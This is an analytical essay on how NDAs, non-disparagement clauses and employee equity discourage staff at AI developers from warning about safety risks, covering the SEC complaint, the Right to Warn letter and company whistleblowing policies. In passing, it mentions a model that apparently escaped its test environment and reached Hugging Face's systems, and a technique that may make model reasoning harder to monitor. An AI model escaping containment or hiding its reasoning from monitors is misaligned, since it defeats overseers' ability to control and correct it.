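Nobody has measured how much OpenAI's agreements changed what its former staff said. Economists have studied the broader question of how NDAs affect what workers say, using laws that narrowed NDAs after the #MeToo movement drew attention to contracts that concealed sexual harassment. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) examines what workers write about their employers on Glassdoor, a website for reviewing workplaces. Such laws took effect in California in January 2019, New Jersey that March and Illinois in January 2020, and stopped companies from using employment contracts to hide certain unlawful conduct at work. California's law covered all unlawful acts in the workplace and applied to contracts that people had already signed.

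The researchers could not see which reviewers had signed an NDA, so they used an earlier survey of 33,000 workers. It found that NDAs covered 57 per cent of the workforce, from 41 per cent in construction to 70 per cent in professional, scientific and technical services. If NDAs suppress criticism, a law that weakens them should change reviews most in the industries that use them most. The researchers measured how much more reviews changed in those industries than in others in states that had changed their laws, then compared this gap with the gap in states that had not. This second comparison removes national trends that affected, say, all technology workers.

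Reviews became more negative. Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports results from the study's journal version, published this year. Average ratings fell by about 6 per cent, mostly because companies with low ratings got even lower ones. Mentions of harassment rose 24 per cent. Reviewers wrote about 8 per cent more in the box for drawbacks but no more in the box for advantages, which suggests that they had been holding back bad news in particular. The 2022 version also found that reviewers had become 20 per cent less likely to hide details such as their job title, and that complaints to the federal agencies for discrimination and workplace safety had gone up.

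Two other studies look at channels closer to those an AI employee might use. Cheng, Li and Yang, in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, found that whistleblowers prompted significantly more inspections by the federal workplace-safety agency in states that restricted NDAs. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that weaker NDAs led to more news about companies, and to more negative news.

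The obvious weakness of this evidence is that the laws came during a national debate about workplace secrecy. Sockin and colleagues attribute 20 to 30 per cent of the effects on ratings and identity to news coverage, and they found a similar, temporary fall in ratings after the Harvey Weinstein scandal, more than a year before the laws. The comparison between industries deals with part of this problem. Still, the public debate probably encouraged some workers to speak up, so the law only had to reduce their fear a little.

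These numbers may be too low or too high for AI developers. Few Glassdoor reviewers stood to lose millions of dollars, so OpenAI's agreement may have had a much larger effect than an ordinary NDA. But the laws freed people to discuss illegal conduct, often anonymously and as one of thousands of employees. Such a law wouldn't help an AI researcher who criticises a lawful decision to release a model, and on a team of twenty it isn't hard to work out who wrote an anonymous post.

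### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In the summer of 2024 one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC. On 1 July their lawyers wrote to its chair, Gary Gensler, asking for an investigation, and Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave the letter to the press.

The complaint relied mainly on the SEC's Rule 21F-17(a). The rule, which also applies to private companies, forbids impeding anyone from telling SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, and it expressly covers threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement. An employer can therefore break it with the wording of a contract alone. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality statement for witnesses in internal investigations, although the SEC knew of no case in which KBR had stopped anyone from contacting it. By that standard, it would be no defence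 for OpenAI to say that it never used its powers.

The lawyers alleged four violations:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves secret.
- Employees had to give up the compensation that the government pays to whistleblowers, a point that Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) also reported.

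The SEC had penalized other companies for similar terms, including BlackRock and Health Net, which made departing employees waive whistleblower awards. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan paid $18 million over agreements that kept clients from speaking freely to the agency. In several such cases, including KBR's, the SEC penalized the company even though it had promised to fix its contracts.

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, and that it had voided the non-disparagement terms in May and updated its documents. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August asking for the new agreements and a record of every request since 2023 from an employee seeking to disclose information to federal authorities. If employees did need permission, that record would have shown how often they sought it and whether the company refused. Grassley's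 staff had already asked for documents twice in July without getting any, according to a Washington Post story in the Press Herald (2024). Five other senators asked OpenAI whether it would also give up its power to keep people out of tender offers. The company did not answer that question and repeated that it had never cancelled vested equity, although its June notice to shareholders had already largely given up that power.

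No SEC action against OpenAI over the agreements has since become public. The agency rarely comments on investigations that end without charges, so it may have investigated and dropped the matter, or never opened a case.

Even a successful case would have protected only reports to the SEC about possible breaches of securities law, which is all that Rule 21F-17 covers. The rule could help an engineer who believed that OpenAI had misled investors about its safety testing, but not one who believed only that the testing was too short and wanted to tell a newspaper or Congress.

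### Similar clauses at other developers

Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses, but in narrower circumstances. At the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, alleged that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign such agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had included standard non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June, about a week after OpenAI's reversal, and had never tied them to vested equity.

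The severance that companies usually offer to people they dismiss is a bonus, and it tends to be worth some weeks or months of pay. A person who refused OpenAI's release could have lost vested equity that represented years of earnings.

The secrecy was much the same, however. In the same reply, McCandlish wrote that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that some past agreements had been "unclear" on this point. He also promised that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against people who raised concerns about safety. A former employee answered that his agreement had explicitly barred him from discussing its existence or terms. McCandlish then said that everyone could now talk about having signed one, whatever the agreement had required. Anthropic released that former employee from his agreement entirely, but its promise about safety left open whether it might enforce the clauses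 over other criticism. Like OpenAI, it kept its mutual agreements in place.

Much less is public about the exit terms at Google, Meta and xAI. A former OpenAI researcher who had also worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company, described a more ordinary obligation there, a time-limited non-solicitation agreement. One person's contract is weak evidence about such a large company, and an agreement that forbids people to mention it can stay hidden for years, as OpenAI's did.

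## How equity affects an employee's willingness to speak

Equity can keep staff quiet even at a company that never threatens to take it back. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements relied on that threat, but an AI employee considering speaking out today is more likely to face ordinary pressures, such as shares that vest next month or the risk that a worrying news story might lower the share price. Equity can also make speaking out easier, since someone who has already sold a few million dollars' worth can afford to resign.

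### How equity discourages speaking

Unvested equity is probably the most common source of pressure, because people who leave normally lose it whether or not their contract mentions criticism. Many share plans have a waiting period, or cliff, before any equity vests. In the technology industry this is traditionally 12 months, so someone who leaves after 11 gets no equity. After the cliff, equity vests in instalments, so an employee who puts off a difficult decision until the next one vests will soon have another instalment to wait for.

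A clawback of vested equity is harsher but rarer, since the company needs a contract or share plan that allows it.

A fall in the share price can hurt people who face neither of these risks. If an engineer tells the public that her company's next model is dangerous, and investors believe her, the shares she still owns lose value. She bears this loss even if she stays anonymous.

Companies also have some control over when staff can sell their shares. A private company can penalise a critic without taking shares away, as OpenAI could by excluding people from tender offers. When a company goes public, existing holders usually agree not to sell for a period, called a lock-up. Lock-ups are harder to use against one person because they tend to cover whole groups of holders and end on published dates. But a critic with locked-up shares can't sell them if the price starts to fall.

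Equity's effect on employees' beliefs is the hardest to measure and could be the largest. Someone with $5 million riding on a company's success has a reason to think that the company is careful, and probably works among people with the same reason. Such a person sees nothing to report, so nobody has to threaten them into silence. It isn't clear how much of this optimism comes from the equity, because optimists are more likely to join the company. *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, cites earlier research suggesting that companies pay in stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) when their employees are already too optimistic about the company's value.

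### How equity can make speaking easier

Once an employee has sold shares, the company can't cancel the proceeds and a fall in the share price can't reduce them. The money can also replace a salary for years. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, notes that other AI researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. This fits the idea that people speak once they can afford to, though long-serving employees have also had more time to find something wrong.

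People who keep their shares gain financially from an early warning that prevents a catastrophe, because a catastrophe caused by the developer's model might make the shares worthless. But whoever gives the warning bears most of the burden and shares the benefit with every other shareholder. A shareholder who expects a catastrophe could also sell beforehand and say nothing.

### The expected cost of speaking

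A simple sum captures the financial pressures other than the effect on beliefs. It leaves out salary, legal fees and lost friendships.

Expected cost = (a × U) + (c × V) + (b × d × V) + (f × H)

- U is the unvested equity that the person would lose by leaving, minus any equity that a new employer would give them instead, and a is how much speaking raises the chance of losing it.
- V is the vested equity that the person still owns, and c is the chance that the company cancels it because the person spoke.
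- b is the chance that the company leaves the person their vested equity but stops them from selling it, and d is the fraction of its value that they would lose as a result.
- H is all the equity that the person keeps, and f is the percentage by which the warning lowers its price.

The following three examples use invented numbers. In the first, a new hire has a $4 million grant that vests over four years with a six-month cliff, and she is three weeks short of the first $500,000. She would have to resign to say what she wants. Another employer would give her $2.5 million in place of the remaining $3.5 million, so she would lose the $500,000 plus the $1 million difference, which makes U $1.5 million.

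The second person is the hypothetical former OpenAI employee from the previous section, who has $2 million in vested units and $200,000 in other savings. He thinks that if he publishes a criticism, there is a 5 per cent chance he will lose the units and a 30 per cent chance he will be excluded from tender offers, which would halve what the units are worth to him.

The third employee has worked for years at a developer that has since gone public. She has sold most of her shares and has $5 million in the bank after tax, $2 million in shares that she can sell at any time, and $1 million in unvested equity that a new job wouldn't replace. She thinks that speaking would raise her chance of being fired by 50 percentage points.

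| | New hire, weeks before first vesting | Former employee under OpenAI's old terms | Long-serving employee after a listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested equity (a × U) | 100% × $1.5m = $1.5m | $0 | 50% × $1m = $500,000 |
| Cancelled equity (c × V) | $0 | 5% × $2m = $100,000 | $0 |
| Exclusion from sales (b × d × V) | $0 | 30% × 50% × $2m = $300,000 | $0 |
| Fall in share price (f × H) | $0 | 1% × $2m = $20,000 | 2% × $2m = $40,000 |
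| Expected cost | $1.5m | $420,000 | $540,000 |

The new hire can cut the cost of speaking by a third if she waits three weeks. A cliff may therefore delay more warnings than it prevents, but a delay can matter a lot if the company plans to release the model next week. After the cliff, her equity would vest at about $83,000 a month, so she would still be tempted to wait, but less strongly.

For the former OpenAI employee, the expected loss from exclusion from tender offers is three times the expected loss from cancellation, because exclusion seems more likely. OpenAI's assurance that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity would therefore have addressed only $100,000 of the $420,000.

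The long-serving employee's expected cost is higher than his, but she can bear it far more easily. Economists often allow for this by assuming that losing half of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth. On that assumption, and ignoring the fall in price, speaking is as bad for him as losing about $570,000 for certain, a quarter of his wealth. For her, the equivalent loss is about $520,000, or 6 per cent of her wealth.

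Her financial interest in preventing a disaster offsets only part of what she loses from the fall in price. If her warning makes a disaster that would wipe out the shares 1 percentage point less likely, that is worth $20,000 to her, half of that loss. Owning more shares wouldn't change the proportion, because it would multiply both figures equally.

### Jacob Coxon's forfeited equity

Jacob Coxon was in much the same position as the new hire when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI. He had worked there for four months, and he told Mills that employees' equity began to vest only after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said.

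Mills gives no figure for what he lost. By his account, his first equity would have vested in about November, the month Anthropic listed. Someone who wanted to make money from Anthropic's shares would have waited, so his timing is good evidence that he meant what he said, though it has no bearing on whether he was right.

Coxon still had a financial stake in the industry through his equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. This could have given him an interest in damaging a competitor, but his warning was about AI developers in general, and anything that made investors nervous about Anthropic would probably have made them nervous about OpenAI too. The OpenAI equity may also have made it easier for him to resign, depending on how much he had and whether he could sell it, which Mills does not report.

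OpenAI's 2024 policy change may also have helped him. Under the old terms, a former employee who criticised AI developers, including OpenAI, could have put their vested units at risk.

Coxon is a single case, and we know about him because he didn't wait for his equity to vest. Nobody knows how many employees with similar worries have stayed until theirs vested, or how many of them were less worried by then.

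### Equity at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in late 2026

Competition for staff has shortened cliffs. OpenAI cut its cliff from 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was abolishing the cliff, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI made a similar change in the summer of 2025. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI wanted new employees to take risks without worrying about losing their jobs before receiving any equity. OpenAI presumably had ambitious projects in mind, but the change helps a new employee who objects to a release just as much. With a similar grant at OpenAI, the hypothetical new hire would probably have kept most of her first $500,000.

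WNYC's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* noted in June 2026 that OpenAI was widely reported to be planning a listing. Until OpenAI lists, its staff depend on tender offers, and on OpenAI's rules for those offers, to sell their shares.

Anthropic's staff used to depend on company-run sales too. In the company's first buyback, in 2025, current and former employees with at least two years' service could sell up to 20 per cent of their shares, to a limit of $2 million each, according to Maginative's *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation*. An employee who wanted to criticise the company after eighteen months there could not have sold any shares in it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the company planned another sale, at a valuation of at least $350 billion.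 Staff sold less than investors had hoped to buy, according to SightsIn Plus' *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (2026).

The low take-up could mean that employees believed in the company, or only that they expected a listing at a higher price. If they expected a higher price, they were right, because November's listing price valued Anthropic at more than three times as much. In either case, many people who could have made themselves more independent by selling shares chose to keep them.

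Anthropic's shares, which the company had sold at $83 each, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. They opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). An employee's 100,000 shares would have lost $2.3 million in value over those two days, with no whistleblower involved. The effect of a single warning on the price might be hard to notice among swings that large.

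EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) counted options on about 1.77 billion shares and about 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which turn into shares as they vest. At the listing price, these were worth about $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, gives the same total. The average is a poor guide to what a typical employee has, because early employees probably have far more than recent ones and the prospectus doesn't break the awards down by person. It is also before tax and the cost of buying shares with the options, which is small at an average of $2.91 a share.

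The stock units matter more to anyone thinking of leaving, because none of those counted had vested by 19 November. Anthropic's staff could therefore have lost at least $85 billion by resigning, or about $16 million per employee, though the same warning about averages applies.

Lock-ups still cover most of the rest. Staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026) in *An important barometer for investors' AI appetite*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) explains that the 10 per cent was a cap for a group that included officers, directors other than the founders, and former employees and consultants. MarketWatch puts the amount at 315 million shares. Anthropic's investors and staff can sell up to 1.3 billion more on four dates between 15 December and 2 February, and another 1.7 billion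 after the company publishes its annual results. Further releases follow over the next year.

These terms give a critic more security than OpenAI's did in 2024, when former employees could sell less than current ones in some tender offers. Anthropic's former and current staff were in the same group on the first day, and a public prospectus lists the later dates. The timetable also allows a rough test of whether cashing out makes people freer to speak. If it does, more Anthropic employees should leave with public warnings in 2027 than in 2026, though a worse incident or a new law could produce the same result.

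The listing may also increase the social pressure to stay silent. At $83 a share, a 1 per cent fall would cost Anthropic's employees about $2.3 billion in total, and anyone who caused it would work alongside the people who had lost the money. In a laboratory experiment, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, found that the prospect of other people's judgement could make participants less or more likely to report wrongdoing, depending on the circumstances. An employee at a newly listed company might reasonably expect strangers to approve of a report but colleagues to disapprove.

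xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 and raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX staggered its lock-up as well. After the first release in the summer, another 12.9 billion shares were due to become available by mid-2027, as The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* reports. The listing price was $135, and the shares closed at $118.24 on 23 July, according to a briefing in The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. An xAI researcher with locked-up SpaceX shares would have lost 12 per cent by then and had no way to avoid it. Most of SpaceX's business is rockets and satellites, though, so a warning about one of xAI's models would probably move the price less than a similar warning would at Anthropic.

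### Research on stock options and whistleblowing

Nobody has tested whether equity silences AI employees, but accounting researchers have studied the question in cases of fraud. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) examined 784 cases at 663 American companies that shareholders had sued between 1996 and 2011 over misleading accounts. They compared these companies with all those in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, that faced no such allegation, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016).

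Misleading accounts usually push the share price up, so an employee with stock options gains for as long as the deception lasts. According to Posner (2016), a summary of the research on a law firm's blog, companies gave ordinary employees options on an average of 2.49 per cent of their shares while they were misreporting, compared with 1.62 per cent in the comparison group.

Misreporting companies where no employee blew the whistle had also granted more options during the misreporting than those where one did, at 2.44 per cent of their shares compared with 1.37 per cent. (Both figures are below the 2.49 per cent average for all the misreporting companies, presumably because the comparisons use different subsets.) Counting all the options that employees had built up, the figures were 6.14 and 3.47 per cent. Call and colleagues concluded that companies use options to discourage whistleblowing.

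*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* describes its evidence as "circumstantial", because the researchers could not observe why anyone reported or stayed silent. Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, agreed and found the results puzzling in several respects. I think the evidence that options are associated with silence is better than the evidence that managers grant them for that purpose. Giving options to thousands of employees is an expensive way to buy the silence of the few who know about a fraud. The misreporting companies had also been granting options at a rate of 2.17 per cent before the misreporting began, so more than half of the gap between them and other companies probably already existed.

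Even the link between stock options and silence has other possible explanations. Companies that give staff a lot of options are often young and fast-growing, with weak accounting departments and loyal employees, and they might have fewer whistleblowers even without the options. The study's data also did not show when the options vested.

Scheetz and colleagues tested the effect of vesting in an experiment with 211 participants. They varied whether a person's options would vest soon or much later, and whether the options were worth anything at the current share price. People with valuable options were more willing to report a fraud than people with worthless ones when vesting was near, but less willing when it was far off. The sum above would instead predict the most silence among people with valuable options that were about to vest.

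One explanation is that people with a lot to lose want to stop a fraud before it ruins the company. Another is that employees who can sell their shares first lose little by reporting the fraud afterwards. Half of the study's participants who held stock options in real life said they would sell their shares if they discovered a fraud and had the chance, which would be illegal insider trading.

The experiment asked people what they would do in an imaginary case, and the researchers have marked the paper as undergoing substantial revision, so I wouldn't put much weight on it. But another study had a similar result for restricted stock. According to Scheetz and colleagues, *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) found that people with unrestricted stock were less willing to report than people with restricted stock. Someone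 who can't sell for years may care more about the company's long-term health than about next week's price. If so, a lock-up could make some AI employees more willing to report a danger, at least to their managers.

It's hard to say how far these findings apply to AI developers, where the amounts of equity are much larger. Anthropic's outstanding options alone cover about 13 per cent of its shares, compared with 6.14 per cent at the misreporting companies that had no whistleblower, though the comparison is rough because Anthropic's figure may include executives. Employees who stay silent about fraud also know that investigators may eventually find the false accounts and the shares will collapse, but a researcher who stays silent about a risky model will probably see nothing bad happen, because most risky releases don't end in disaster.

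### Ways to reduce the cost

The simplest remedy is a binding promise never to cancel vested equity. This costs nothing to a company that doesn't intend to cancel any, so a refusal would suggest that the company wants to keep the option. The promise has to be in the share plan or the employee's contract, where a court can enforce it, because a new chief executive could reverse a statement on social media. Any exceptions need careful wording. Companies have legitimate reasons to recover pay from executives who falsify accounts, but an exception for "misconduct" could cover disclosing confidential information, as many whistleblowers do.

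Such a promise would remove only $100,000 of the former OpenAI employee's $420,000. A promise of equal access to tender offers, whatever a person has said since leaving, would remove another $300,000. OpenAI largely made that promise in June 2024. Neither promise would help the new hire, who has no vested equity.

A company could help an employee who hasn't reached her vesting cliff by shortening or abolishing it, as OpenAI has. It could also promise that employees who lose their jobs soon after reporting a danger will keep vesting for perhaps another year. Some people who expected to be dismissed for poor work would then report a safety concern just to keep vesting, so somebody independent would have to decide which reports were genuine. The promise also wouldn't help people who resign, as Coxon did.

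Rewards could compensate people for what they lose by speaking, but this is difficult at AI developers because employees can have so much equity at stake. Butler and colleagues found that money made whistleblowing significantly more likely and did little to weaken people's other motives. A separate experiment (NC State, 2015) suggests that an offer can turn reporting into a financial decision. Its co-author, Taylor, warned that people may then stay silent if the amount seems too small, and advised companies to concentrate on protections against retaliation that employees trust. An offer of $100,000 might therefore make someone with $16 million in unvested stock less likely to report.

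Collier's *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes research which found that whistleblowing becomes less likely once rewards rise too high, because employees no longer receive the information they would need to report a problem. An AI developer that feared a $50 million claim might tell its safety staff less.

Preset trading plans, in which employees fix the dates and amounts of their share sales in advance, may help at listed companies. Anthropic considered requiring its rank-and-file staff to use them, according to The Standard. A whistleblower on a plan could show that she hadn't dumped her shares just before speaking out, and her sales would continue without any decision by her managers. But if the plan spread her sales over a long period, she would be exposed to changes in the share price for longer.

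None of these measures changes what people believe about a company that is making them rich. The only reliable way to keep equity from influencing those beliefs is to give some people none. Anthropic has done this at the top. Its *Form S-1* (2026) describes a trust of "financially disinterested" trustees with the power to elect a majority of the board. A developer could do the same for a few of the staff who judge whether a model is safe to release, and pay them in cash. It would probably have to pay them a great deal, because their colleagues would be earning millions from shares, and some good candidates would still turn the job down.

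## The right-to-warn letter and the company policies that followed

OpenAI dropped most of its exit terms in May 2024, but other AI companies could still use similar ones, and insiders had no clear rule about what they could say or to whom. On 4 June, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter with thirteen signatories, asked the leading AI companies to commit to four principles on how staff could raise concerns about risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published policies that partly meet these principles.

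### Who signed, and what they argued

Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously. OpenAI could still exclude former employees from tender offers then, so those who signed by name were taking a financial risk.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work behind today's AI, endorsed the letter, as did Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Kokotajlo and another former OpenAI employee, Daniel Ziegler, organised it, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders who want to raise concerns. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group for free.

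The signatories argued that AI companies knew more about the risks of their systems than the public did. The companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public, and they had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Employees could tell the public about these risks, but confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the company, which might be ignoring the problem. Ordinary whistleblower law didn't help much because it focuses on illegal acts, and many of the dangers the signatories feared weren't illegal.

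The point about the law has held up well. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, imagine an OpenAI employee who warned a government body in advance that a model might escape its test environment and reach Hugging Face's systems, as one did this year. They think it is unclear whether existing law would have protected that employee, since a warning about a risky test need not describe a crime.

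The letter's main weakness is that it gives no example of a danger that a company had concealed. The signatories' confidentiality agreements may have stopped them from giving one, but readers can't check this. The signatories also assumed that public knowledge would change a company's behaviour where the law didn't. OpenAI's reversal over its exit agreements is some evidence for this, but the news coverage in that case threatened the company's relationship with its own staff. A company may be slower to give way over a risk to strangers.

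OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Held pointed to the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline opened in April, and to a new safety committee. Google did not answer journalists' requests for comment.

### The four principles

Under the letter's first principle, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risk, and would not punish critics by "hindering any vested economic benefit". That wording is broad enough to cover cancelling vested equity or excluding its holder from a tender offer. It does not cover unvested equity, which is most of a recent employee's equity.

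Under the second principle, the company would set up a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Verifiable anonymity means staff don't have to take the company's word that it can't identify them. The independent organisation would matter most when the board had approved the decision an employee was concerned about and no regulator had power over it.

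The third principle would let insiders raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property. A researcher could tell a newspaper that she thinks the company tests its models too quickly, but she probably couldn't publish the test results.

Under the fourth, the company would not retaliate against people who make confidential information like those results public "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that once a company has an adequate anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent organisation, employees should use it before going public. Until then, in their view, employees should remain free to go straight to the public. They also accepted that employees should never release confidential information unnecessarily.

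Suppose a tester finds that a model gives useful help with making a pathogen, and managers plan to release it anyway. If the company had an adequate process for reporting the finding, she would use it first, and could go to the press if nobody acted. Otherwise she could go to the press immediately. Companies would therefore have a reason to build a good process, because employees would then bring problems to them first.

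The signatories didn't define "adequate" or "failed", though, and they set no deadline. If the board reads the tester's report, consults its experts and decides she is wrong, she may think the process has failed while the company thinks it has worked.

European whistleblower law is more exact about when it protects people who go public. According to a summary for European staff in an appendix to OpenAI's policy (OpenAI, 2026), it may protect them if an earlier report brought no appropriate action in time. It may also do so if they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent or manifest, or that reporting to the authorities would expose them to retaliation or lead someone to destroy the evidence.

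### Trade secrets, dangerous details and mistaken warnings

AI companies' main objection is that disclosure would expose their trade secrets. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied on this ground against laws that protect whistleblowers. The signatories let companies protect trade secrets when employees raise concerns openly, but their principle on confidential information has no such exception. A strict exception would probably have made that principle useless, because the same fact can be both commercially valuable and important for safety. For example, the evidence that Anthropic cut from METR's assessment might help competitors, but it would also help outsiders judge how fast AI is advancing.

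OpenAI is much stricter. In a statement about its revised policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and said that its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. It cited the technology's implications for US national security. That is a reason to keep secret the details that a hostile government could use, such as how a company trains or guards its models. But OpenAI's rule covers every trade secret, including ones that would be no use to a foreign government.

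Some information is dangerous no matter who owns it. If a model writes instructions for making a toxin, those instructions may not be anyone's trade secret, so the letter's exception wouldn't clearly cover them. The duty not to release confidential information unnecessarily probably would. The tester could usually tell the public that the model failed without publishing what it wrote, and an independent organisation could examine the output in private, which is probably the best reason for including one.

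Employees can also be wrong, and the signatories didn't require a concern to be reasonable. An engineer who misread a test and published the result would have the same promise of protection as one who read it correctly. OpenAI's policy is better on this point because it protects concerns based on a reasonable belief, which covers honest mistakes but not claims the employee knows to be false.

Even a disclosure about a real problem can set back people who are trying to fix it. On 1 September 2026 The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI later fired, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the article had undermined their work on getting companies to limit such techniques together. Some people suspected them of the leak,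 which gave them a reason to distance themselves from it. Still, companies might plausibly become less willing to negotiate if the subject of the talks appeared in the press.

### OpenAI's policies of 2024 and 2026

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. The three-page policy (OpenAI, 2024) let staff report to a manager, the personnel department, the legal team or the Integrity Line. OpenAI would investigate alleged breaches of the law or the employee handbook, but it would refer concerns about its business or policy choices, including product launches, to the teams that oversaw the subject. An employee who thought a launch was dangerous might therefore have ended up appealing to the people who had planned it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out another conflict of interest, in that the legal team that handled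 reports would also have to defend the company.

The 13-page revised policy of January 2026 puts the compliance team in charge and has a separate category for "AI Safety Concerns", which covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers or society. The team reviews each concern with experts in the subject and can then pass it to senior managers, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee, or conclude that the right people are already dealing with it.

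OpenAI states that this review is meant to establish whether "the right decision makers" have acted on sufficient information, and that it is not a formal investigation. The reviewers don't have to decide whether the model is safe. The review could therefore help an employee who thinks executives never saw a worrying test result, but it offers little to one who thinks they saw it and are taking too big a risk.

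OpenAI does investigate misconduct, so how it classifies a report matters. A breach of its safety policies counts as misconduct only if it was intentional. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as an example of a safety concern. An employee who discovers that someone skipped a required test usually can't know whether the omission was deliberate, and finding out might take an investigation. The 2024 policy didn't require intent, so the new one looks narrower in this respect.

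The deadlines also favour reports of misconduct over safety concerns. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It promises to tell people who report safety concerns anonymously when the review is over, but sets no date.

OpenAI's policy lets staff report to government agencies or Congress without telling the company first, but it gives no similar freedom to approach journalists or independent safety organisations. OpenAI lists leaks to the media as misconduct that staff should report. Only the European appendix mentions any protection for former employees or for people who go public. OpenAI says it can't trace people who use the Integrity Line anonymously. The signatories had wanted staff to be able to check such claims, but OpenAI doesn't explain how they could.

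When AIWI sent OpenAI a critique of the 2024 policy, OpenAI replied that a revision was already under way. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. It called the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer, but criticised the lack of an appeals process and noted that nothing in the policy makes the promise against retaliation legally binding. Most American technology workers are "at will" employees, whom a company can generally dismiss without giving a reason, so a voluntary promise may not help them much in court.

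### Anthropic and the companies that publish less

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary safety framework. Employees can report anonymously through a system called NAVEX. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at that time was Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern the officer's behaviour. Sending those reports to the president only partly solves the officer's conflict of interest, since he has a stake in showing that the company follows the scaling policy even when a report doesn't accuse him.

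Anthropic lists two other channels, an emergency system for incidents of harmful use and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous even though Anthropic has followed its scaling policy would probably have to use the forum.

AIWI praised Anthropic for publishing its policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. The praise was a little generous, because California's SB 53 took effect two weeks later and requires large developers to give some staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anthropic did go further than OpenAI by promising internal and external reviews of compliance with the policy.

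AIWI also reports scores from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The scores measure whether a company's contracts leave staff free to report safety problems. Anthropic received ten out of ten because it had said explicitly that neither NDAs nor non-disparagement agreements can prevent such reports. OpenAI and Google received seven, and Meta and xAI received zero. A zero means that the company has made no public commitment, but its contracts may still allow such reports.

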